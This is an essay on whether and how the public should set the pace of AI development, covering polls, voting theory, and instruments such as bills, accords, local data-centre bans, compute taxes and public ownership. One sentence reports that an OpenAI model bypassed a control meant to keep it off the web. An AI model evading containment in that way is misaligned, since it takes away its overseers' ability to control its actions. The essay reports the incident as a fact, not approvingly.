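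Nuclear power shows what such a limit might look like. In 1986 the American nuclear regulator set a goal that accidents at a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of dying suddenly in an accident. Appointed commissioners chose that number, but anyone can understand it and argue that it should be lower without knowing how a reactor works. Engineers then have to work out how to meet the goal.

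The same division would be less clear for AI. Engineers have decades of data about pumps and valves, whereas estimates of the risk from advanced AI differ more than tenfold. If the law set a maximum risk of 1%, whoever produced the official estimate would in effect decide whether to go ahead. The public would keep more of the decision if the law instead limited things that inspectors can check, such as the computing used in a training run or how soon a company uses a new model, though these measure danger less directly.

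Choices that look technical can also be political. Lazar and Pascal give the example of choosing a model's training data, where they expect the public interest to conflict with investors' returns. Some companies already ask the public for advice. Lazar and Pascal welcome this but distinguish it from democratic control, because the company still chooses the questions and decides what to do with the answers. A useful test of democratic control is whether the company has to stop when the public says no.

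### Could democracy survive the growth?

Public control depends on democratic institutions still working when people need them. Full automation could weaken those institutions by making most people poorer. In *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, Dorrell considers growth of 20% to 30% a year and notes that German unemployment was just over 30% in 1933, the year Hitler took power. Trust in political institutions also fell in Portugal, Greece and Spain as unemployment rose during the eurozone crisis.

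Governments might also run short of money. Dorrell reports that taxes on employment made up just over 67% of American government revenue in 2024 and 46% in Britain. If American employment taxes fell by half, the government would lose a third of its revenue just as more people needed its help. It could tax the owners of AI instead, but they can move their money abroad. Dorrell cites a study by researchers at the International Monetary Fund, in which a 15% tax on capital income in Britain reduced total household income by more than twice as much as it raised, although many households were still better off. A government that depended on a few AI companies for most of its revenue might listen to them more than to voters.

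The historical evidence is more about unemployment than growth. Germany and southern Europe were in deep slumps. Japan grew by roughly 10% a year in the 1960s and West Germany by about 8% in the 1950s, and both became stable democracies. But both also had plenty of jobs, so they are poor evidence of what happens when fast growth leaves most people without work.

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explains why losing work could matter even if people had enough money. Throughout history, the rich and powerful have needed other people as workers and soldiers. After the Industrial Revolution caused upheaval and raised the threat of socialist revolution, governments built welfare states and public schools to prevent unrest. If machines could do the work and the fighting, elites would have less reason to keep those concessions, or to pay a basic income to people they no longer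 needed. Carvalho considers this outcome unlikely but catastrophic, and thinks it could happen without explosive growth. The danger comes from replacing people, so an economy that grew just as fast but still needed them would be safer.

Democracy could also fade without anyone attacking it. Lazar and Pascal expect that if AGI were better than officials at drafting rules and running services, people would be tempted to hand it those tasks, and later to let it set priorities too. Humans would keep the formal power to overrule it, but decades of experience with automation suggest that people supervising a machine stop checking it when it is nearly always right. Citizens who had stopped giving the AI orders would have little left to decide, even if it obeyed perfectly.

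If any of this is right, people will have the most power over AI before it can replace them. Hollywood screenwriters struck for nearly five months in 2023 and won protection against some uses of AI in scriptwriting, and American dockworkers later won protection against fully automated equipment. Strikes work because employers need the workers who are striking. Dorrell quotes Tyler Cowen's prediction that opposition will be much greater once AI visibly changes people's lives, but by then workers may have lost some of their bargaining power.

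Legislatures are also slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He writes that in four years AI went from barely managing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. If a parliament started work only after a crisis, AI might make its law obsolete before it passed.

People who decide early know less about what they are deciding, and a vote this year on the right growth rate for 2040 would be close to a guess. But the public can settle who decides before it settles how fast the economy should grow. A legislature could rule now that no company may take certain steps, such as letting AI build its own successors without human supervision, until the legislature votes to allow them. It could hold that vote when researchers know more. The legislature could repeal the rule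 if it proved too cautious, but if it waited to pass one, a company might take the step first.

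## Which public, and what it wants

When a legislature makes AI companies wait, it acts for the voters of one country. The companies with the strongest public models are American. Americans are about 4% of humanity, but people almost everywhere use those models or could lose their jobs to them. So anyone who thinks the public should set the pace has to specify which public they mean.

### The boundary problem

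People can't settle by vote who should be allowed to vote, because somebody would first have to decide who could take part in that vote, and so on without end. The political theorist Frederick Whelan described this in 1983 as democracy's boundary problem. In practice, countries inherit their electorates from old wars and treaties. That matters little when a country sets its school holidays, but much more when it decides whether to build a technology that could transform or endanger every other country.

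One common answer is that people should have a say in the laws they have to obey, so an American law on AI is a matter for Americans. Another is that everyone whose interests are at stake should have a say, which for AI means nearly everyone. The philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that nobody can tell whose interests are at stake in a vote until they know how it turns out. A vote on training a dangerous model affects the whole world if it passes and hardly anyone if it fails. He concluded that, in principle, almost everyone should have a vote on almost every decision.

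The best argument for a national electorate is that it can enforce its decisions. American courts can stop an American company, and American voters can remove a government that lets the company carry on. But a national electorate may ignore most of the danger. A one-in-a-thousand risk of extinction amounts to eight million expected deaths, of which only about 340,000 would be American.

A vote of all humanity would count those deaths equally, but no institution could hold one. Many governments don't allow free elections at home and wouldn't allow one on AI. The United Nations General Assembly gives each state one vote, so Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has as much say as India, with more than 1.4 billion. If votes were proportional to population, India and China together would have over a third of them.

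People who aren't born yet will live with the results for longest, but they can't vote or tell anyone what they want, so anyone who speaks for them will partly be expressing their own views. Counting a vote for each of them would leave the living with no real say, because the people born over the next 750 years would outnumber everyone alive today by about twelve to one. Wales gives future generations a more limited voice through a Future Generations Commissioner, who reviews the decisions of public bodies and makes recommendations but can't block anything.

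The philosopher Derek Parfit raised a deeper difficulty, which is that our choices affect who is born. A different growth rate would lead people to meet different partners and have different children, so most of the people born in 2100 after a slowdown would never have existed without it. They could hardly complain that it made them poorer. They would still probably care much more about humanity surviving, and about nobody seizing permanent power, than about growth taking off a few years sooner. Their claims are therefore a good reason to avoid irreversible mistakes, but don't help much in choosing a growth rate.

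### When a rich country slows down

Imagine a rich country with 50 million voters, 60% of whom want to cap data centres and accept slower growth. A poor country has 30 million voters, and 90% of them oppose the cap because faster growth abroad would bring them a cheap malaria drug and more customers for their exports.

| Electorate | For the cap | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Rich country | 30 million | 20 million |
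| Poor country | 3 million | 27 million |
| Both together | 33 million | 47 million |

The cap passes in the rich country and fails in a joint vote, although nobody has changed their mind.

The poor country has a serious complaint, because its children may die of malaria while the people who chose the delay stay rich. The rich country can reply that it never owed anyone a new drug. If its people decided to work shorter hours, they would also invent and import less, and few would say foreigners should have a vote on that.

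The reply is much weaker if the rich country votes to go faster and its AI might cause a catastrophe. The country would then be putting people abroad in danger without asking them, which is worse than failing to help them. Foreigners therefore have a stronger claim to veto reckless speed than to veto caution.

The rich country should still consider the harm its caution does to others. It could exempt medical research from the cap, as far as that is possible with general-purpose models, or pay compensation. If the poor country lost $3 billion a year in trade because of the cap, full compensation would come to $60 a year for each voter in the rich country. Voters who wouldn't pay that for a slower pace probably don't value it enough to justify the loss to others. Compensation works much less well for deaths, so the rich country should give the drug priority over trade.

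The poor country might also be divided. Korinek and Stiglitz warned that AI could take away developing countries' export markets. If that happened, the country's factory workers might support the cap while its patients opposed it.

### What Americans say about the pace

In the best-known recent poll, conducted from 24 to 28 September 2026, the AP-NORC Center asked 2,140 American adults whether AI in the United States was developing too fast, not fast enough or at about the right pace. Of the respondents, 64% said too fast, 27% about right and 8% not fast enough, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. "Too fast" was the answer of 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The poll also found that 39% of respondents trusted neither party to handle AI well.

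*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares this result with polls from Quinnipiac University, Fox News, and YouGov (for The Economist and CBS News).

| Poll in 2026 | Sample | Subject of the question | Too fast, slow down or stop | Right or current pace | Too slow or speed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September | 1,202 adults | What companies should do | 77% | 14% | 5% |
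| Economist/YouGov, October | 1,381 registered voters | How fast AI is advancing | 71% | 21% | 1% |
| AP-NORC, September | 2,140 adults | How fast AI is developing | 64% | 27% | 8% |
| Fox News, January | 1,005 registered voters | How fast the use of AI is moving | 59% | 33% | 6% |
| CBS/YouGov, September | 2,051 adults | What companies should do | 55% | 37% | 7% |

Both the highest and the lowest figures come from questions about what companies should do. Quinnipiac offered the options of stopping or slowing down "until their safety can be evaluated", while CBS gave no reason for either. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% wanted companies to stop, compared with 12% in the CBS poll. The polls were about a week apart, so the wording probably explains much of the gap, though the pollsters also reached people in different ways. Fox asked instead about how fast people are putting AI to use.

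*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which half said AI was moving too fast. Voters in both parties also agreed that the American public, rather than billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide the future of AI. However, few people would choose billionaires over the public, and the poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a politician whom the AI industry had worked to defeat. The voters also ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about, so many might not change their vote over it.

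### How the options change the answer

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys with random samples. When the Pew Research Center offered a middle answer, 37% chose it, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, and 9% were more excited than concerned. When Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, 55% chose harm and 34% chose good. The size of the positive group depends heavily on the question, but it was smaller than the negative group in all five surveys.

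Roser left out opt-in polls, which anyone can join, because they can be badly wrong. In one, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked a random sample the same question, 3% agreed.

The alternative a poll question offers can matter as much as its wording. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes an opt-in poll of 1,007 likely voters. 57% chose to ban local data centres when the alternative was allowing them with no AI rules, but only 38% did when the alternative included safety rules and job protections. A politician could truthfully quote either number as the level of support for a ban.

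Splitting an option into several answers can also make it look unpopular. When Fox News asked voters in December 2025 who should oversee AI, the technology industry came first with 28%, ahead of state governments with 26% and Congress with 24%. But another 11% chose the president, so 61% in total wanted some part of government to do it. That is close to the 62% who preferred government-led standards to company-led ones in the AI Policy Institute's poll.

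Polls even differ on the views of young people, who will live with AI the longest. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that people under 30 in the AP-NORC poll were more worried about AI's speed than people over 60. The AI Policy Institute found that 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 or older. Both results could be right, since a young person could be excited about AI and still want it to slow down, but the AP-NORC poll is also better evidence because it used a random sample.

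### What other countries want

Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) covers 32 countries. On average, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI products and more likely to expect benefits, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Across all the countries, excitement and nervousness were almost equally common, and people often felt both.

Gallup found a similar divide. Chalfant (2026) reports in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* that positive feelings about AI outnumbered negative ones in 34 of 37 countries, but worry was high in the West. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes a survey in which people in Nigeria, Vietnam, India and Brazil were the most hopeful, often because they expected AI to bring economic growth. Even so, a Pew survey of 37 countries found that more people expected AI to destroy jobs than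 to create them, according to Lippert (2026) in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*.

More than half of humanity lives in Asia, so a world electorate would probably be more favorable toward AI than an American one. Someone who wants a global vote because they hope for a pause might not get one.

People can be enthusiastic about AI and still want strict rules. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between proposed regulations shown in pairs. The proposals varied at random in their aim (safety or innovation), author (governments or technology firms) and scope (national or international). People chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44%. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States and weakest in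 India and China. In China it was too small to distinguish from chance.

The same experiment gives some evidence about whether people want these decisions made nationally or internationally. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules. China and the United States could do most to slow AI, but Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference.

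### Why this isn't a growth rate

In the AP-NORC poll, most people also said that growing the American economy was a highly important aim for AI policy. Since 64% said AI was developing too fast, at least 14% must have given both answers, and the true share could be much higher. The two answers are compatible, because people can rate two aims as very important without saying how much of one they would give up for the other.

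People who answer "too fast" also don't indicate how much of a slowdown they want. One might expect AI to add a percentage point to annual growth and be happy to do without it. Another might expect 20% growth and prefer 5%. A third might think AI will wreck the economy and want to slow AI down to protect growth.

The third person isn't unusual. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline*, from early 2026, 38% of Americans expected AI to harm the national economy over the next ten years and 19% expected it to help. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll in which 42% said AI hurts the economy and 27% said it helps. An economist who takes support for slower AI as support for slower growth would misunderstand many of these people.

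Some pollsters have asked about the trade-off more directly. Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up*, from January 2024, reports a poll that weighed the promise of better lives and richer economies against safety risks. In it, 47% of respondents favored slowing down, 24% favored speeding up, and 29% took neither side. In 2025, Gallup found that 80% of Americans would keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% would put speed first. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that most of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter regulation even if the United States might lose its lead as a result.

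None of these questions includes a growth rate, and no pollster appears to have asked how much growth people would give up for a given reduction in risk. Researchers could easily ask this using pairs of proposals like Lundgren and Tallberg's, but varying future income, unemployment and the chance of disaster. People would find incomes easier to judge than growth rates. If their pay kept up with the economy, someone who earns $50,000 today would earn about $61,000 after ten years of 2% growth, or about $108,000 after ten years of 8% growth.

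### One issue and a stable winner

Suppose such a survey existed, and five voters wanted growth of 1%, 2%, 3%, 8% and 20%. Each voter prefers rates closer to their favourite. The first three voters would choose 3% over any higher rate, and the last three would choose it over any lower rate. The middle voter's favourite therefore beats every other rate in a two-way vote. The economist Duncan Black proved this result, called the median voter theorem, in 1948.

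In a majority vote, 3% would also beat 6.8%, the average of the five favourites. If the last voter wanted 200% growth instead of 20%, the average would rise to 42.8%, but 3% would still win. Majority rule doesn't measure how strongly people feel, which can be unfair to a minority but here protects the group from extreme demands.

The result depends on who may vote. If two people from a poor country joined and wanted 10% and 12%, the middle voter would be the one who wanted 8%.

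Americans seem to favor mandatory safety standards as a stable middle option on AI rules. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, respondents preferred standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a temporary ban on more powerful AI by 66% to 21%. They preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. Standards would therefore win whatever order the options were voted on. However, the poll's description of the standards mentioned benefits such as preventing bioweapons, which may have increased support for them.

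### Two issues and no winner

Voters also care who gets the money. The next example has three groups of equal size and three policies that each divide the gains differently. The figures are percentages of today's output.

| Policy | Workers gain | Retired people gain | AI owners gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% growth | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 8% growth, AI assists workers | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| 20% growth, AI replaces workers | 0 | 1 | 19 |

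If each group votes for its own income, workers and owners choose 8% over 3%, retired people and owners choose 20% over 8%, and workers and retired people choose 3% over 20%. Every policy loses to another one, so whoever sets the order of the votes can determine the result. If the first vote is between 3% and 8%, 20% wins the second vote, but if the first is between 8% and 20%, 3% wins the second.

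Compensation doesn't remove the problem. With 20% growth, the country could give workers 8, retired people 3 and owners 9, which would beat all three policies in the table. But workers and retired people could vote to take 10 each and leave the owners with nothing. The owners could then win the workers back by offering them 11. In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that when voters care about two or more issues, there is usually some series of majority votes that leads from any outcome to any other.

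Real legislatures are steadier than this, partly because parties bargain over many issues at once and rules make settled questions hard to reopen. A country could also settle each group's share of the gains before it votes on the pace of growth. If a constitution guaranteed each group a third, 20% growth would give each of them 6.7. In this example, which leaves out the risks, all three would vote for 20% if they trusted that no later majority could change the shares. Without that trust, workers and retired people would be sensible to vote for 3%, even though neither group opposes growth.

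## Laws, referendums, taxes and public ownership

Elected governments and voters can already change the pace of AI by passing laws, holding referendums, taxing or capping computing, and taking stakes in AI companies. By December 2026, Americans had proposed most of these measures and tried a few.

### Amodei's five principles

In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei outlined a possible federal law. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, meaning those with the most capable models. Parekh summarises its five principles:

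- Companies would assess the risks each time they started training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed private testers would test models, with the power to block both releases and training.
- Embedded evaluators, which Anthropic has already accepted, would become compulsory.
- A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
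- A company could not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability unless its safety and security had improved to match.

The waiting period most directly affects how fast AI capabilities advance. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14 days for itself.

How much a waiting period slows research depends on how much better the new model is. Suppose researchers must use the old model for 60 days before switching to the new one. If the new model would make research 20% faster, they could have done the same work with it in 50 days, so the rule delays them by ten days. If it would make research three times as fast, the delay is 40 days. A waiting period therefore has little effect on ordinary progress but slows research more as AI becomes better at improving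 itself. With a 60-day wait, at most about six models a year could each help to build the next, however fast research became.

METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. A waiting period removes only the newest model's contribution to that speedup. A company might also avoid the waiting period by making many small upgrades, none "significantly" better than the last. Evaluators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a full waiting period.

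The fifth principle could be much stricter than the fourth, because if safety research stalled, companies would have to stop at the threshold, perhaps for years. Amodei calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, but he also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Amodei wants the federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for the harm they cause even if they obey the law. Mowshowitz agrees with both points and calls it absurd that politicians tried in 2025 to block state AI laws without passing a federal one. A federal minimum would let one large state slow much of the industry. If the federal waiting period were 60 days and California's were 90, companies with researchers in California would have to wait 90 days or move the work.

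In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asked for a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration that could block models posing unacceptable dangers in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Congress has not passed anything like this. So far, California, New York and Illinois have passed transparency laws, which make dangers easier to see but don't limit the speed of AI development.

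### A ban and a voluntary accord

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter bill in September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. One definition covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Another covers any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity.

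The first definition could arguably cover models already on sale. If so, the bill would take away products people use now and reduce economic output far more than a ban on future systems would.

The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). People who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be dissolved.

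Congress would choose to start the pause, but the department would largely decide when it ended. A president who disliked the pause could appoint someone to write weak rules quickly, while one who liked it could let the rule-writing take years. Congress could limit both dangers by requiring itself to vote on the rules by a fixed date.

Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti thinks it is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. The Democrats' gains in the November elections may improve its chances, although President Trump could still veto it.

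Trump preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding", as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The companies agreed to have internal controls that track dangerous abilities, a dedicated team to run the controls, an outside auditor to check them, and an independent board committee to oversee the work.

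None of these commitments limits how fast a company improves its models. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, adds that the companies had already adopted several of them. They also don't always work, since OpenAI had recently disclosed that one of its models had bypassed a control meant to keep it off the web.

The Accord now has a timetable. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that officials and company leaders agreed in December on deadlines for its four main goals. The companies are to hire auditors by 31 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives January dates for control standards and board reviews. A company that missed these deadlines would suffer some embarrassment but break no law. Amodei called the Accord only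 "a start", while David Sacks presented it as proof that companies were accepting responsibility. Its text mentions future "laws or regulations", so Congress could still make the audits compulsory.

### Forty-one votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local data centre measures, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Voters sided against data centres in all but one, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four towns there banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five others banned them entirely.

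These bans are easy to enforce, because nobody can build a data centre in secret and a town can refuse the permit. They reduce investment in the town immediately, but they slow AI itself only if companies can't build somewhere else. Twenty-five megawatts can power very roughly 10,000 to 20,000 advanced AI chips, far fewer than the largest training runs use, so even the milder bans keep out the data centres that matter most for how fast AI capabilities improve.

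The votes are weaker evidence of how fast people want AI to advance than the results suggest. Trapnell reports that voters worried about water, electricity, land and noise. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, describes anger over utility costs and pollution, and a fight that Black environmental organisers have waged for years. A voter with these worries might welcome faster AI if the data centre were in another state. Amodei, however, thinks hostility to data centres is largely an outlet for broader economic anxiety about AI. He wants AI companies to cover any rise in electricity prices, and it would be informative to see how towns voted if they did.

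The 41 places are also probably not typical, since people tend to organise a ballot where they expect to win. But in an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres, so opposition extends well beyond the towns that voted.

State governments have been more hesitant. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* counts at least twelve states with proposals for a temporary ban on construction. Maine's legislature passed one, but the governor vetoed it.

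The same article, from a socialist magazine, opposes moratoria. It argues that they would probably worsen the concentration of wealth they are meant to prevent, and that they raise serious concerns about fairness. A moratorium could concentrate wealth by making data centres scarce. Suppose one company owns 80 of a country's 100 data centres and rents out each one for $1 billion a year. If demand grows during a moratorium and the rent rises to $1.5 billion, the company's income rises from $80 billion to $120 billion without it building anything, and no competitor can build a data centre to undercut it. Higher prices would also be harder for a village clinic to afford than for a bank.

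Local bans can be unfair in another way. A rich town can afford to turn down the tax revenue, so the developer may go to a poorer town that can't. A national limit would prevent this, and if the government auctioned the right to build, the public would receive much of the money that existing owners would otherwise gain from scarcity. I find this unfairness objection convincing against a patchwork of local moratoria, but much weaker against slowing AI in general.

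### Switzerland's vote on planetary limits

On 9 February 2025, Swiss voters faced a question much closer to growth itself when they voted on a constitutional amendment proposed by the youth wing of the Green party. It would have given Switzerland ten years to bring the environmental impact of its consumption within planetary boundaries, measured against its share of the world's population. It covered the climate, biodiversity, water, land, and pollution from nitrogen and phosphorus. The amendment lost in every canton, with 69.8% of voters rejecting it nationwide. Turnout was about 38%.

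The government opposed it. Opponents argued that ten years was far too short, and that the country could meet the deadline only with drastic rules and bans, which would raise prices and damage the economy. Their point about time was strong, because reducing an impact by two thirds in ten years means cutting it by more than 10% every year.

In 2016, 63.6% of Swiss voters also rejected a similar proposal with a later target date of 2050. The Swiss don't oppose all environmental limits, though. In 2023, 59% approved a law that aimed for net-zero emissions by 2050 and relied mainly on subsidies. Two years earlier, they had narrowly rejected a climate law that would have made petrol, heating oil and flights more expensive.

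The Swiss and American results are fairly consistent. Someone who votes against a data centre in Ohio gives up little, because they can still use a chatbot that runs in Texas. Swiss voters would themselves have had to pay for the limits. A national vote to slow AI would resemble the Swiss one if people expected it to lower their incomes. The result might be different if they thought AI threatened their jobs or lives, as many Americans do.

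Winning a referendum doesn't guarantee change. In 2014, 50.3% of Swiss voters approved annual limits on immigration. Parliament then passed a law without any limits, because limits would have broken an agreement with the European Union. A vote for slower AI would similarly leave legislators to decide what "slower" meant.

### Taxes and caps on computing

A government can also slow AI by making computing more expensive or scarcer. It can tax each unit of computing that companies use, or it can cap the total and issue permits that companies can trade. Under either policy, companies give up the uses that are worth less to them than the tax or the permit price. The government can't be sure how much computing companies will use under a tax, or what permits will cost under a cap.

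The economist Martin Weitzman analysed this choice in 1974, and a small example shows why it matters for AI. Suppose the government doesn't know how much companies want computing. The value of an extra unit starts at either $8 billion or $12 billion, with equal probability, and falls by $1 billion with each unit used. Computing above some unknown threshold would cause a terrible accident, and that threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between five and nine units.

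| Policy | Units used if demand is low | Units used if demand is high | Average benefit | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax of $5 billion a unit | 3 | 7 | $39.5 billion | 25% |
| Cap of 5 units | 5 | 5 | $37.5 billion | 0% |

The tax is better by $2 billion before counting accidents, because it lets companies use more computing when computing is worth more. But if demand is high, they use seven units, which has a 50% chance of causing the accident. The overall chance of the accident under the tax is one in four, so the cap is better if the accident would cost more than $8 billion.

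A tax works better when harm builds up steadily. If each unit does $5 billion of damage, with no threshold, the tax is better by $2 billion. This remains true if the damage could be either $2 billion or $8 billion a unit, as long as it averages $5 billion and is unrelated to demand. Uncertainty about the size of the harm therefore doesn't by itself justify a cap. A cap is safer when harm rises steeply beyond some point and the government can't predict how companies will respond to a tax.

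Pollution from data centres mostly builds up steadily, so a tax suits it well. The risk of a model escaping its developers' control is much more like a threshold effect, rising sharply once the model is capable enough, which favours a cap on the largest training runs. That cap would need regular revision.

No government appears to have tried either policy on AI computing, but Europe has capped carbon emissions since 2005. It issued too many permits at first, and by 2007 their price had fallen almost to zero. Europe has tightened the cap over the years since, and the power stations and factories under it now emit about half as much as they did in 2005. A first cap on computing could easily be too loose as well, and a two-year mistake would matter far more for AI than for carbon.

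Taxing automation is harder than taxing computing. A tax office can count chips in a data centre, but it can't easily tell whether a piece of software replaced a worker or helped one. A company might also avoid the tax by never hiring the worker. South Korea's "robot tax" of 2017 only reduced a tax break for companies that invested in automation. But a tax on automation can change the direction of technology much more precisely than a general tax on computing, which would charge a laboratory looking for cancer drugs as much as a company replacing its call centre.

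### Sharing profits or controlling the pace

Public ownership can give people a share of AI's profits, control over its pace, or both. *How to Make AI Serve the Public*, a plan from the advocacy group One Project, proposes both. The public would hold a governing share in every AI company above a certain size, through institutions independent of the party in power. People would also receive an AI dividend and decide together how to spend it. One Project thinks the most likely opportunity for this is a crisis in which AI companies need a bailout and the government demands shares in return.

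Two American deals from 2025 show that a government's financial stake in a company can be separate from its control over it. The government took about 10% of the chip company Intel, but agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Taxpayers gain if the shares rise, but they have little say over what Intel does. At U.S. Steel, the government took a "golden share", which pays no dividends but lets the president veto certain decisions, such as closing plants. A golden share in an AI company could let the president veto the start of a large training run. But a president could also use the same power to stop a company from slowing down.

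A sovereign wealth fund, which invests money for the public, is usually closer to the Intel stake. One Project's example is the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil revenue and has paid residents a dividend every year since 1982. If a national fund owned a tenth of an AI company that paid out $50 billion a year, each American would get about $15. The dividend would become important only if AI profits became a large part of the economy. Amodei suggests other ways to share the gains, including taxes on AI companies, a higher tax on capital gains, and investment accounts for everyone, but none of these lets the public decide the pace.

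Sharing the gains could even speed AI up, since voters with a reliable dividend would have less reason to oppose fast growth.

Public ownership would also worsen the conflict of interest that tax revenue creates. Suppose a one-year pause would cost an AI company $100 billion in profit. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21%, the government would lose $21 billion in tax. If it also owned half the company, it would lose half of the remaining $79 billion, bringing its total loss to $60.5 billion, nearly three times as much. The pause might still be worth it for the country, but the finance ministry would have a stronger reason to oppose it.

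Something like this happened with tobacco. American states sued cigarette companies over the harm they did, then gained a financial interest in the companies' survival. In 1998, the states won a settlement worth more than $200 billion, with annual payments that depended on how many cigarettes the companies sold. Five years later, an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal against a verdict in another case. The company warned that it might miss its next payment to the states, and more than 30 state attorneys general supported a smaller bond.

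One Project presents the popularity of Alaska's fund as an advantage, because people fight to keep institutions that improve their lives. But people who would fight to keep a dividend might also fight a pause in AI development that reduced it. A government could limit this conflict by putting its AI revenue into a fund that invests in many industries, and by giving the power to stop training runs to a regulator whose budget doesn't depend on AI profits. These measures might not be enough, since Norway invests its oil money abroad and its government still licenses new drilling.

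A legislature could instead require AI companies to operate under non-profit control. The directors would have no duty to earn as much as possible for shareholders, so they could choose to go slower. In the best-known test of this arrangement, in November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. This showed that a board with legal control has little power if the staff and investors can take the work elsewhere, although the dispute wasn't openly about pace. Non-profit control also doesn't give the public a vote, since the directors usually choose their own successors.

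### The instruments compared

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Instrument | Who chooses | Speed it acts on | How it is enforced | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's five principles | Congress | Capability, deployment | Testers and embedded evaluators | An outline only |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, then a new department | Capability, deployment | Prison, dissolution of companies | Introduced, not law |
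| White House Accord | President and companies | None directly | No legal penalty | Signed, with auditors due by 31 December |
| Data-centre ballots | Local voters | Output first, then capability and deployment | Building permits | 40 of 41 went against data centres |
| Referendum on planetary limits | National voters | Output, direction | Parliament writes the laws | 69.8% of Swiss voters said no |
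| Tax on computing | Legislature | Capability, deployment | Tax office counts computing | Apparently untried on AI |
| Tax on automation | Legislature | Deployment, direction | Tax office, with difficulty | South Korea reduced a tax break |
| Tradable cap on computing | Legislature and regulator | Capability, deployment | Permits and inspections | Apparently untried on AI, effective on European emissions after a weak start |
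| Wealth fund or passive stake | Government | None directly | Shareholders' rights to profits | Alaska has paid dividends since 1982 |
| Golden share | Government | Depends on the decisions it covers | Veto | In place at U.S. Steel |
| Non-profit control | Directors | Capability, deployment | Directors' votes | OpenAI's board had to reverse itself in 2023 |

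## Citizens' assemblies and mass consultations

The Ohioans who voted on data centres and the Swiss who voted on planetary limits mostly had to study the question in their spare time. Legislators have more time, but they also have to fund campaigns and please party leaders. Citizens' assemblies are one way to avoid both problems. Organisers choose members by lottery so that the group resembles the population. The members hear evidence, deliberate and then make a recommendation or decision. By November 2021 the OECD had counted almost 600 assemblies, according to DemocracyNext, an institute that promotes them.

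### From the lottery to the recommendation

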